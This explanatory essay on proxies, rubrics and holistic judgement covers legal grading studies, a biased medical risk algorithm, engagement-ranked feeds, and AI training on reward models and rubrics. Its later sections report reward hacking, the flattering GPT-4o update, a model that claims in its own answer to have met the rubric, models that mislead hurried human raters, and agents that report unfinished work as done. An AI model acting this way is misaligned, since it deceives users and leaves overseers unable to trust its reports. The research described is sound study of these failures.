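The result is useful for activities whose outcomes nobody records. If the manager rated 100 old rotas, the library could give its scheduler a formula based on her ratings without defining what makes a rota good. But the formula could only weigh features that someone had listed, such as staff numbers and opening hours. If she had marked a rota down because two librarians on it dislike each other, the formula would treat the lower rating as random error.

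### Lawyers who scored and lawyers who compared

JudgmentBench provides evidence for the other side. Yang and colleagues recruited 51 practising lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. They used 30 realistic tasks, such as redrafting an indemnity clause in a client's favour or preparing questions for a first client interview. For each task, they had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, write documents at three levels of quality by instructing it to be "intermediate", "good" or "excellent" in six respects, including precision, completeness and nuance.

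The lawyers alternated between two methods. On one task, they scored three documents, one at each level, against a rubric written by legal experts. On the next, they compared that task's three documents in pairs and chose the better one each time. No lawyer used both methods on the same task.

Yang and colleagues pooled the results for each task and checked whether the pooled results put the three levels in the intended order. The average rank correlation with that order was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Comparisons were also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes each, compared with 4.7 minutes for a rubric score.

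The gap between the methods was much smaller for individual judgements. A lawyer comparing two documents chose the supposedly better one 66.9% of the time, while a pair of rubric scores ranked it higher 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half, against 50% for guessing. Pooling the comparisons still produced a near-perfect order because each pair of levels within a task received 17 of them on average. If each comparison is right 67% of the time, independently of the others, the majority will be right about 93% of the time.

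Pooling helped the rubrics much less. Averaging the lawyers' scores put two levels in the right order in only 57% of cases. More scores won't fix a rubric that doesn't distinguish between the levels, and on about three-quarters of the individual criteria, documents from different levels received the same number of points. The criteria were still mostly relevant. In the five rubrics that Yang and colleagues examined, 67 of the 84 items matched one of the six qualities they had varied, most often completeness. But an excellent memo and an intermediate one may both get the point for mentioning the relevant clause, even though only the excellent one explains it well.

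### How much of the advantage was length

The experiment's main weakness is that it defines quality by the instruction given to an AI model. Before the study, a lawyer with over 30 years' experience thought the differences in quality resembled those in junior lawyers' work. But the model varied all six qualities together, while a real memo may be thorough and still unclear.

In 99.3% of the comparisons, the document intended to be better was also longer, so always choosing the longer one would have matched the intended answer far more often than the lawyers did overall.

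Yang and colleagues therefore asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 pairs again, keeping each excellent document but having the model write a longer version of its weaker rival. The lawyers preferred the excellent document 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% originally. If being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it, length accounted for about 66% of the excellent documents' original margin above 50%, and the lawyers would have chosen them 57% of the time had lengths been equal.

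The 57% is not far above the 54.2% for rubrics, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable. The 57% covers only pairs that include an excellent document, and the researchers reversed the lengths only for comparisons. Preferring longer documents also may not be a bias, since a longer memo may deal with an exception that a shorter one ignores, and the extra words may have made the weaker documents better.

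The results by experience also fit poorly with the idea that comparison draws on expertise that lawyers can't put into words. Lawyers with four to seven years' experience picked the intended document 74.3% of the time, compared with 55.7% for those with at least 20 years. The most experienced group had only seven lawyers, so the difference may be due to chance. Or perhaps senior lawyers value something that the model's instructions didn't produce, such as brevity, in which case the intended order is a poor standard for judging them.

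The experiment is good evidence that pooled comparisons can detect a difference that these rubrics mostly miss, but weaker evidence that the comparisons identify better legal work.

### What a rubric can check

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested rubrics against scientists' opinions. Ten scientists proposed 15 follow-ups to their published or forthcoming papers and said what a successful follow-up would have to do. An AI model turned these conditions into rubrics, which the scientists edited. Nine AI agents then tried to carry out the research and write it up. One of the nine, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, also graded all 135 papers, none of which met every condition.

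To test the grading, Lee and colleagues gave the original papers' authors three of the AI-written follow-ups each, without saying which agent had written them. They split the scientists' responses into individual points and checked whether the rubrics covered each one and whether the grader agreed:

- On whether a paper had achieved its stated goal, the rubrics covered all 41 points and the grader agreed with every one.
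- On weaknesses that a reviewer would raise, the rubrics covered 125 of 133 points, and the grader agreed on 104.
- On scientific quality and impact, the rubrics covered 55 of 73 points, and the grader agreed on only 35.

On quality, one scientist complained that the papers didn't tell a story. Another said that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how that work had motivated the new method. The rubric had two items on this, and the grader gave the paper credit because it compared its method with several earlier ones, but the comparisons didn't provide the explanation the scientist wanted.

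The perfect agreement on goals is less impressive than it looks, because Lee and colleagues mainly measured whether the grader shared the scientists' criticisms, and a grader that failed everything would have done well. The disagreements don't prove that rubrics can't capture merit either, since a person might have applied the same rubric more perceptively than the AI. Even so, the pattern is plausible. A library could use a checklist to confirm that a librarian gave correct advice about a housing form, but would struggle to list what made the conversation kind.

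Even the measurable part of a rubric can go wrong. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, describe nine ways in which rubrics fail, including vague wording, missing criteria, duplicated criteria and weights in the wrong places. They measure how essential a criterion is with a formula from the psychologist C. H. Lawshe:

(*n* − *N*/2) / (*N*/2),

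where *n* of *N* experts call the criterion essential. If four out of five do, it scores 0.6. If only one does, it scores −0.6.

Aich and colleagues had an AI model play five experts and judge which criteria in 48 expert-written rubrics were essential. In 10 of the rubrics, the less essential criteria tended to carry more weight. A librarian scored on such a rubric could give a visitor the wrong deadline and still do well for greeting him and tidying the desk. Because the judgements of what was essential came from an AI model, the finding doesn't prove that about a fifth of expert rubrics have their weights backwards, but it is a reason to check them.

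### Why both findings can be right

The formula studies checked predictions against a later outcome. If an admissions tutor expects a student to do well and the student fails, the tutor was wrong. JudgmentBench used the order that the researchers intended as its standard, and *Into the Unknown* used the scientists' own opinions, so neither study could show that an expert's holistic judgement was wrong in this way.

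But many outcomes in the formula studies are also proxies. Kuncel and colleagues include supervisors' ratings as a measure of job performance, and a grade average combines the judgements of many teachers. So part of the formulas' advantage is in predicting someone else's holistic judgement. If the library's managers like staff who look busy, a formula that predicts their ratings will favour applicants who look busy, and its choices will seem good. Although a supervisor's rating isn't the true value, it is still better evidence than an interviewer's impression, because the supervisor has watched a year of work.

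The formulas and rubrics were also built differently. In Kuncel's studies, experts and formulas used similar information, and researchers had often fitted the formulas' weights to real outcomes. In JudgmentBench, lawyers who compared documents could respond to anything on the page, while lawyers with a rubric could give points only for the items it listed, using weights the rubric's writers had chosen in advance. Changing the weights can't make up for something important that a rubric omits. So the rubrics' poor results don't imply that a well-fitted formula would also do worse than holistic judgement.

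Comparative judgement also relies on a formula, since a statistical model combines the judges' holistic choices. Kuncel and colleagues say that people are good at collecting information but less good at combining it. Pooling many people's choices reduces the effect of one judge's bad day, much as a model of a judge does. In that respect JudgmentBench is consistent with Meehl's view, because the lawyers noticed what was good about a document and a formula combined their choices. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* describes a similar division, in which people choose what to look at and models combine it.

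Pooling doesn't explain the whole difference, because a single comparison also beats a single rubric score, by 66.9% to 54.2%. Some of that gap probably comes from length, and some may come from real quality that the rubrics missed. JudgmentBench can't separate the two. But nothing in it supports letting one expert decide by intuition when a formula and a record of outcomes are available.

### Whether AI judges can replace people

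The main drawback of holistic judgement is the time it takes people, but AI judges could give the verdicts instead. Yang and colleagues tried eight AI judges on the legal documents, and all eight did better with comparisons than with rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8 picked the intended document 89% of the time, far more often than the lawyers did.

This doesn't make it a better judge of legal work. Always choosing the longer document would have done even better, and a related model had written all the documents. Agreement with the lawyers can also be misleading. The rankings from GPT-5.4-mini's comparisons had an average correlation of 0.611 with the lawyers' rankings, against 0.375 for the larger GPT-5.4. But the smaller model's choices were also easier to predict from surface features such as word count and number of headings, so it may have agreed with the lawyers partly because it responded to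 the same features they did.

When GPT-5.4 graded with rubrics, it tended to score better documents below worse ones. It gave the better documents more points for their content but also deducted more for errors and irrelevant material, perhaps because there was more text to find fault with. When Yang and colleagues ignored the deductions, GPT-5.4 scored excellent documents above intermediate ones in 83% of tasks, up from 37%. The same change made little difference to the lawyers' scores. A rubric that works tolerably for people can therefore fail when a model applies the penalties more readily.

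Agreement among several AI judges may not be a good reason to trust them. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) compared five AI models with human raters on 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. When rating how natural the language was, the AI judges agreed with one another as much as people did, with an average correlation of 0.36 in both cases. But the correlation between an AI judge and a person was only 0.21, or 58% of the correlation between people. That share was 66% for spotting invented content and 88% for judging whether an answer met the task's checkable requirements.

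Averaging cancels errors only if the judges make different ones. If these correlations stayed the same as the panel grew, an unlimited panel of such AI judges would correlate at only 0.21/√0.36 ≈ 0.35 with one person's ratings of language, compared with √0.36 = 0.60 for an unlimited panel of people. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that combining real AI judges moved the scores towards what the judges had in common rather than towards people's views.

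Some of the five models, such as GPT-4, are now old, and newer ones may do better, especially in languages with more training data. But the contrast between subjective and checkable questions fits what Lee and colleagues found with a much newer judge, GPT-6 Astra. In a repeat test, it gave 86.5% of the papers the same overall grade all four times, so inconsistency was probably not the main reason it had trouble judging scientific merit.

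For now, an AI judge is a reasonable choice for checking whether a librarian's advice matched the housing rules. Before using it to judge whether she was kind, the library would have to compare the AI's verdicts with those of several visitors, and check how often the visitors agreed with each other. If two visitors agree with each other much more than either agrees with the AI, the AI is missing something they both care about.

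### An experiment that could settle the matter

To find out whether holistic judgement or a list of criteria is more accurate, researchers would need to apply both to the same cases and compare the results with a later outcome that neither method defines. The library could do this with 600 real visits to its help desk, if visitors agreed to let librarians write up the visits in accounts of similar length.

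1. Assign judges at random to rate each visit as a whole, score it on a rubric, or compare pairs of visits.
2. Give each group the same total time, not the same number of judgements. At the lawyers' speeds, 47 minutes would be enough for ten rubric scores or about 25 comparisons.
3. On half the visits, fit new weights to the rubric's criteria using what later happened to the visitors, and build a model of the judges' overall ratings.
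4. On the other half, see how well each method predicts whether visitors submitted their forms, whether they still had a home a year later, and how they themselves felt about the visit.

The results could separate explanations that the existing studies mix together. If better weights made the rubric as accurate as the comparisons, its criteria were fine but had been badly weighted. If it was still less accurate, it was probably leaving something out. If comparisons were more accurate only after pooling, the benefit would come from using many judges, and the library could get it by averaging ordinary ratings. If the model of the judges was more accurate than the judges themselves, the library could use it for routine cases and leave unusual ones to people. Adding AI judges to the test would show whether they predict what happens to visitors or only agree with one another.

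The experiment would be most conclusive for housing, where the outcome doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. For the conversation, the closest thing to an outcome is what the visitor says about it afterwards, which is also a holistic judgement. A formula could learn to predict that judgement only if someone had first asked him for it.

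## What happens when AI systems are trained or run on proxies

If the library collected the widower's verdict, it could train an AI system to aim for it. Developers have already given AI systems many proxies for what people want, and researchers have checked some of the results against what the proxies stood for. The best evidence concerns systems whose target was a forecast of medical spending, clicks, human approval or rubric scores.

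### Medical spending in place of medical need

US health systems run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra appointments and a team of nurses. Places are scarce, so many health systems use software to find the patients who need them most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used software product, which Senator Ron Wyden (2024) later said came from the company Optum.

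The software used one year of a patient's insurance claims to predict the patient's costs the following year. Its users wanted to predict health needs, but no dataset has a variable called "future health needs", as Obermeyer (2024) told a Senate committee in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*.

The software predicted spending about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, above which the software automatically picked patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, 26.3% more than the 3.8 among White patients.

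The cause was a gap in spending. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year to treat than white patients. They may have found it harder to get to a clinic or take time off work, trusted doctors less, or received different treatment once they arrived. The software did not use race as an input, but because it predicted spending accurately, its predictions reproduced the gap.

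Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect on who got help by simulating a fairer selection. They replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the White and Black patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The share of patients above the cut-off who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models on the same kind of data, each with a different target. For each model, they looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores:

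| What the model predicted | Share of all spending | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable spending (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did reasonably well at finding patients who scored high on the other models' targets. But the choice of target nearly doubled the share of Black patients, a difference that someone comparing overall accuracy might have missed.

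Review by doctors did little to correct the problem. The software referred patients above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who could consider them for the programme. Of the patients who eventually enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and the difference could easily be chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have produced 26.9%. Administrative rules also affected who enrolled, so the doctors may not be solely responsible for this result.

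Changing the target worked much better. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. When it worked with the researchers to predict a mixture of health and spending instead, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This is good evidence for the defenders of proxies. But the count of illnesses is also a proxy, and it misses undiagnosed illnesses. If Black patients see doctors less often, the real gap may be larger.

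### What has changed since 2019

The remedy has spread slowly. In his 2024 testimony, Obermeyer said that many of the biased algorithms were still in use and that many developers still described predictions of cost as predictions of "health needs".

That year the US government issued a rule against discrimination through "patient care decision support tools" (Federal Register, 2024). Health providers had until May 2025 to comply, but the American College of Radiology noted that the government's plans for enforcing the rule had become unclear. After a court struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity, HHS, the US health department, announced in June 2026 that it would still enforce the protections against racial discrimination. But the rule requires providers to look for risky tools only among those that use characteristics such as race as inputs, and the software in the 2019 study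 did not use race.

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) shows that extra information can make a system worse when its target is a proxy. Suppose patients who live far from a hospital spend less than equally sick patients who live nearby. Adding distance to the model would improve its forecasts of spending but also rank sick rural patients lower. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a method that can compare possible targets for bias using the records of only 1,024 patients.

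*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that spending would have passed conventional validity tests as a measure, but that depends on the test. Comparing predicted with actual spending would have missed the problem. Obermeyer and colleagues found it by comparing scores with diagnoses and blood tests that the hospital already had. A library has no equivalent record of how much a visitor needed help.

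### What people click and what they say they want

Social media companies have a different problem. They record a lot about their users, but most of it is behaviour. A typical feed predicts how likely someone is to like, share or reply to each post, multiplies each probability by a weight, and ranks posts by the total. Code that Twitter published in spring 2023 gave a predicted reply 27 times the weight of a predicted like. People reply to posts that infuriate them as well as posts they enjoy.

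In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Smitha Milli and colleagues tested whether this ranking gave people what they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited about 800 Twitter users and collected two sets of posts for each person, one chosen by Twitter's algorithm and the other made up of the latest posts from accounts the person followed. Participants said how each post made them feel and whether they wanted to see posts like it.

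Engagement was a useful proxy for much of what people wanted, but a poor one for politics. Across all topics, participants slightly preferred the algorithm's choices to the chronological feed. They did not prefer its political posts, which they said made them feel worse about the other political side. Of the political posts the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility towards the other side, compared with 52% and 38% of those in the chronological feed.

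The researchers then re-ranked the posts by what participants said they wanted. This reduced anger and hostility, but it also tended to remove posts from the other political side, so it might have trapped people in echo chambers. People's answers are also a proxy, since someone may say he wants serious news because he would like to be someone who reads it, or reject a post that would have taught him something. The study compared feeds at one moment, so it can't show whether people would be happier after a year with either ranking.

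### How reward models turn approval into a score

A chatbot in training may produce millions of answers, far more than people can rate. Developers therefore ask people to compare a smaller number of answers and train a reward model to predict their choices. The usual model gives each answer a score *r* and assumes that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*r*(B) − *r*(A))).

This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with *r* as the logarithm of an answer's strength. If A scores 1.1 more than B, people should prefer A about 75% of the time. The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

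This method made chatbots much more useful without anyone having to write a formula for a helpful answer. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

Later that year, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect of optimising a system too hard for such a score. Paying people to judge every answer would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model instead and called its scores the "gold" reward. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's choices, then optimised a chatbot against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell.

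Let *d* measure how far the chatbot has moved from its starting behaviour. (Formally, *d* is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) If the chatbot writes *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score, its gain in gold reward is approximately

*d*(*α* − *βd*),

where *α* reflects how quickly optimisation helps at first and *β* how quickly the errors catch up. The gain is greatest at *d* = *α*/2*β*. At twice that distance it is back to zero. With reinforcement learning, the gain is approximately

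*d*(*α* − *β* log *d*),

with different values of *α* and *β*. It then peaks at *d* = e^(*α*/*β* − 1) and, if the formula still holds that far out, returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance.

Gao and his colleagues found that larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the decline or made it milder. But developers could use the formulas to choose a stopping point only because they had a gold reward to fit them to. The experiment also used models that are now very old, and its gold reward was a model rather than a person. The general pattern had already appeared with real people in 2020, when Nisan Stiennon and colleagues trained a system to write summaries that people would like. Moderate optimisation produced summaries that people preferred to human-written ones, but with much more optimisation, people liked the results less even as the reward model's scores rose.

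### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI, the new version's responses aimed to please people by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had made several changes to make ChatGPT more helpful, including adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It noted that users' ratings sometimes favour more agreeable answers, and that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback.

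OpenAI's tests didn't catch the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update because of the good results from users. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to block future releases over qualitative concerns, even if the numbers looked good.

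OpenAI didn't publish a figure for how much more the update flattered people, and its explanation comes from its own investigation of several simultaneous changes, not from an experiment that altered only the thumbs-up reward. The case is still informative because both the training signal and the warning came from overall judgements. Users pressed a button to rate answers they had just received, while the expert testers were looking for problems, and the model hadn't been trained to please them.

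### Training on rubrics

A rubric might seem harder to fool, because it asks a series of specific questions instead of whether someone liked an answer. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on medical and scientific questions. Each question came with its own rubric, and an AI grader decided whether an answer met each criterion. The reward was

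*R* = [Σ*w*>0 *w* · *g* + Σ*w*<0 |*w*| · (1 − *g*)] / Σ|*w*|,

where *w* is a criterion's weight and *g* is 1 if the grader thinks the criterion holds and 0 if not. The first sum covers desirable features and the second undesirable ones, so an answer earns points both for what it includes and for what it avoids.

Suppose a chatbot answers the widower's question about his housing form. Its rubric gives 5 points for stating the deadline, 3 for listing the documents he needs and −2 for making a false claim. If the answer states the deadline, forgets the documents and says nothing false, it scores (5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7. If the grader wrongly thinks that the documents are there, it scores 1. (In the data that Mahmoud and colleagues used for training, every weight was positive, so even criteria about avoiding errors took the form of things to achieve.)

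The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. They gave the answers and rubrics to a panel of three more capable models from different companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Every 25 training steps, they calculated the weighted share of newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected.

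With the weak grader, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Larger versions of the model, with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, had about the same rise in medicine under the weak grader.

The 65% applies only to newly credited criteria, not to the model's total score. The rise doesn't prove that the model was getting steadily better at fooling the grader, because the grader's mistakes make up more of the new credit once real progress slows. Still, the panel's scores show that training had stopped helping. In medicine, they rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak grader's scores kept rising.

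The graders made three kinds of mistakes, in roughly equal numbers. They gave full credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, treated implied points as stated, or accepted statements that were on topic but didn't make the required point. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in almost the same proportions.

### When the grader follows the rubric and the answers still get worse

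Mahmoud and colleagues next had three AI models judge the original model against the one trained with the strong grader. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the medical rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they saw no rubric. Because the same models judged in both cases, a difference in their ability can't explain the disagreement.

Without the rubrics, the judges rated the answers from 1 to 7 in several respects:

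| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics help explain this pattern. About 90.2% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a warning or a particular style. Only 8.6% concerned correctness or things to avoid. During training, answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. The model met more criteria about what to include, but slightly fewer about what to avoid. Its answers also contained more false claims, mostly because they made more claims overall. Brevity competes with completeness, so the decline in brevity resembles what the minimisation theorem predicts for an unmeasured feature, although brevity didn't reach its minimum.

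An important weakness of this result is that the judges without rubrics were AI models, not doctors or patients. They were also told to pay special attention to factual errors and to mark down an answer that lists many items but gets several wrong. This is sensible for judging medical answers, but it penalizes the kind of answer that training had produced. With more general instructions, the judges might have preferred the original less often. A patient might also forgive a long answer if it mentioned the one symptom she was worried about.

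### Where training on rubrics helped

The same model did improve on HealthBench, a separate test that scores medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. With the strong grader, its score rose from 0.214 to 0.316. With the weak grader, which it had learned to exploit, it reached 0.293 at step 200 and lost about a fifth of that gain by step 450, but still finished above where it started.

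But HealthBench scores also come from rubrics. When judges compared answers to HealthBench questions without rubrics, they still rated the trained model slightly lower overall (4.41, versus 4.64 for the original). On questions where most judges agreed on a winner both with and without rubrics, the judges without rubrics chose the original model 57% of the time. Training made answers more complete, but whether it made them better depends on how much people value completeness over accuracy and brevity.

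Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, also report large gains. They first trained a model to imitate how a larger one, which could see the rubric, would have continued the smaller model's own answers. They then trained the smaller model on rubric scores. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this second stage raised the score from 0.582 to 0.673 on HealthBench and from 0.614 to 0.797 on ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions. A different AI judge gave these scores and had to quote evidence from an answer before crediting its content.

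A more conventional method failed badly on another set of scientific questions. The model was first trained to copy complete answers from a larger model that had seen the rubric and been told to maximise the score. After 600 steps of training on rubric scores, 75.2% of its answers contained phrases that referred to the rubric or asserted that the answer was good. When asked to derive a physics formula, the model wrote that it had done so and that its answer was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric. That answer received full marks, while an answer from the other method that contained actual formulas scored 0.648.

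The two methods looked almost equally good until Wang and colleagues told the same grader to ignore such claims and regrade the suspicious answers. The conventional method's overall score then fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the other method's score barely changed, from 0.894 to 0.889.

### A signal for when to stop

Checking answers with three expensive AI models throughout training costs a lot. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a cheaper signal, which they call the self-internalization gap. It works as follows:

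1. Give the model the question and the rubric, and have it write ten answers.
2. Calculate how probable the model finds each word (strictly, each token, which may be part of a word) when it can see the rubric.
3. Calculate how probable it finds the same words when it can see only the question.
4. Subtract the average logarithm of the first set of probabilities from that of the second, and average the result over 300 questions.

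Suppose the model typically gives a word a probability of 0.50 with the rubric and 0.40 without it. The gap is log 0.40 − log 0.50 = −0.22. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.48, the gap shrinks to −0.04, because the model now answers almost as it would with the rubric. If the gap starts to widen again, the model has probably stopped learning to follow the rubric, and the developers should stop training.

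The gap followed the panel's scores closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak grader, both peaked in the middle of training, while the grader's scores rose almost to the end. Stopping when the gap was smallest was modestly better than stopping when the grader's score was highest. Across the three model sizes, it lost at most 0.13% on the panel's score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81%.

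Following Neth's advice to stop in time requires a warning that doesn't depend on the proxy's score, and this signal partly provides one. But it only shows how well the model has absorbed the rubric, so it can warn developers about a poor grader but not about a rubric that leaves something out. With the strong grader, the signal kept improving until near the end of training, yet judges without the rubric still preferred the original model.

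### Whether better graders or fuller rubrics would close the gap

The stronger grader greatly reduced the fall in overall quality, from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Yet even in science, the judges without rubrics preferred the trained model only 37.6% of the time. Even a perfect grader would still have rewarded any answer that met the rubric's criteria.

Fuller rubrics are a less certain remedy. Only adding more facts that an answer should include would probably make answers even longer. Developers could instead give more weight to errors and padding, but nobody can list every way an answer might mislead someone. Penalties can also go wrong. In JudgmentBench, GPT-5.4 deducted so much from longer legal documents that it often scored the better ones lower. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest changing the weights, adding penalties for particular faults and updating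 rubrics during training, but they didn't test any of these. Other researchers have tried rubric dropout, which leaves out some criteria during training.

Quality fell less on HealthBench's questions, but its balanced rubrics, which put 22.5% of their weight on errors and things to avoid, can't explain the difference. The model had trained on the same lopsided rubrics in both cases, and the judges who reported the smaller fall never saw HealthBench's rubrics. One possible explanation is the questions themselves.

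*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), an opinion essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that the problem extends well beyond rubrics. Its author thinks AI systems are improving faster at making their work look good than at doing it, especially on tasks that are hard to check. He describes models that skip the difficult parts of a project, report that they have finished, and persuade an AI reviewer to agree. Runs that cheat may achieve less but look better. He blames this mainly on how developers grade hard-to-check tasks during training.

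The essay relies mostly on its author's own experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which newer models have since replaced. He says he gives them unusually difficult work. He can't see how Anthropic trained them, so his explanation is a guess, though the case of the model that vouched for its own answers fits it well. He gives a 70% chance that the behaviour will be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his, but he thinks it will very likely persist where even experts disagree about what good work looks like, which is where people most need a proxy.

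### When a holistic verdict becomes the target

The judges without rubrics noticed faults that the rubrics missed, perhaps partly because nobody had trained the model to please them. The federal reading test in Kentucky was likewise informative partly because teachers had no reason to prepare pupils for it. Training the model on the judges' verdicts instead of the rubrics could therefore make those verdicts less informative.

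When developers train a system on people's overall judgements, those judgements become a proxy too. People make such judgements when they compare two summaries or press a thumbs-up button. The system whose summaries people liked less after too much training and the flattering version of GPT-4o were both trained on judgements of this kind. A scheduler trained on visitors' overall impressions of the library could go wrong in the same way, by sending the most charming librarian to the help desk instead of the one who knows the housing rules.

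People who check a model's answers themselves can also miss errors, so the weakness isn't only in the reward model. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to judge answers to questions with known solutions. Training on a reward meant to reflect human approval made the model's answers more convincing but no more accurate. On questions about long passages of text, the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24%.

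There is therefore strong evidence that a model of people's verdicts can fail as a training target, and fairly good evidence that training can exploit hurried people directly. The evidence is much weaker for careful experts who have plenty of time and can see how things turned out. Ouyang's results show that training on quick comparisons can do a lot of good before it does harm. None of these studies compared a system trained on rubrics with one trained on experts' considered verdicts, under the same optimisation pressure and on an outcome that neither target defined.

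## How to use proxies in AI decisions without losing what they omit

Rubrics, reward models and overall verdicts can all fail once a system pursues them hard enough, so replacing one with another does not fully solve the problem. Researchers have proposed safer ways to use an imperfect target, but most need some independent sign that things are going wrong, which is hard to get for an activity that leaves no record. It may be better to keep such an activity out of the score and protect it in some other way.

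### Changing the proxy

A proxy that works today may work badly after a system has acted on it for a year, so people could keep changing it. Neth discusses a precise version of this idea from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who define a feature's sensitivity as the change in true value from devoting slightly more resources to that feature. In their method, the proxy at any moment covers only the features with the highest and lowest sensitivity, and the system must hold everything else constant. Given compactness, they prove that this method leads to the best possible state.

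Suppose the library spends 64 hours on lending, 20 on help at the desk and 16 on home visits, and the value of this work is the sum of the square roots of those hours. An extra hour would add about 0.06 to that value in lending, 0.11 in help and 0.12 in visits. The first proxy therefore covers lending and visits, and the scheduler moves hours from lending to visits. Once visits pass 20 hours, an extra hour of help is worth more than an extra hour of visits, so the council must switch to a proxy that covers lending and help. If it keeps switching, each activity ends up with a third of the hours, which is the best division.

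Neth objects that this requires the information that people use proxies to do without. The council would have to measure every activity, since any of them might have to enter the proxy. It would also have to know what an extra hour of each is worth, which means measuring true value. And the scheduler would have to hold constant some activities that nobody can measure. He still accepts that changing a proxy can sometimes prevent failure.

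A less exact way to change a proxy is to retrain it on new verdicts. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), researchers trained a reward model to predict an expert AI model's scores and updated it during training. Each update realigned it with the expert, but the system over-optimised every new version within 200 training steps. A reward model that also learned from the expert's written comments was less prone to this. The researchers could get new scores from their expert at any time, but a council that surveys residents twice a year would update its proxy too slowly to keep up with a fast scheduler.

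Designers also have to find a repair that works. *MONA* (2025), a paper on systems that earn high scores in ways their designers didn't want, notes that patching a reward assumes designers can remove the problem without breaking the system.

### Stopping when things get worse

Neth also considers a less demanding strategy, which he calls "chill optimization". The council builds the best proxy it can and lets the scheduler optimize for it. If the library seems to be getting worse, the council stops the scheduler, looks for a better proxy and tries again. The council doesn't have to know how much worse the library is. The strategy may never produce the best library, or even a better one than today's, because the library could start getting worse immediately.

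The main difficulty is that people often can't tell whether true value is rising or falling, and the effects may also take time to appear. A delay matters more when the system makes changes quickly. In the library example, value is √*m* + √*u*, and the rota starts with 70 hours of lending and 30 of help. If complaints take six months to reach the council, a scheduler that moves one hour a month to lending will by then have lowered value from 13.84 to 13.62. A scheduler that moves all the help hours on its first night will have held value at 10 for six months. Limiting how fast the rota may change would therefore make stopping the scheduler much more useful, and the council could do this without measuring anything new.

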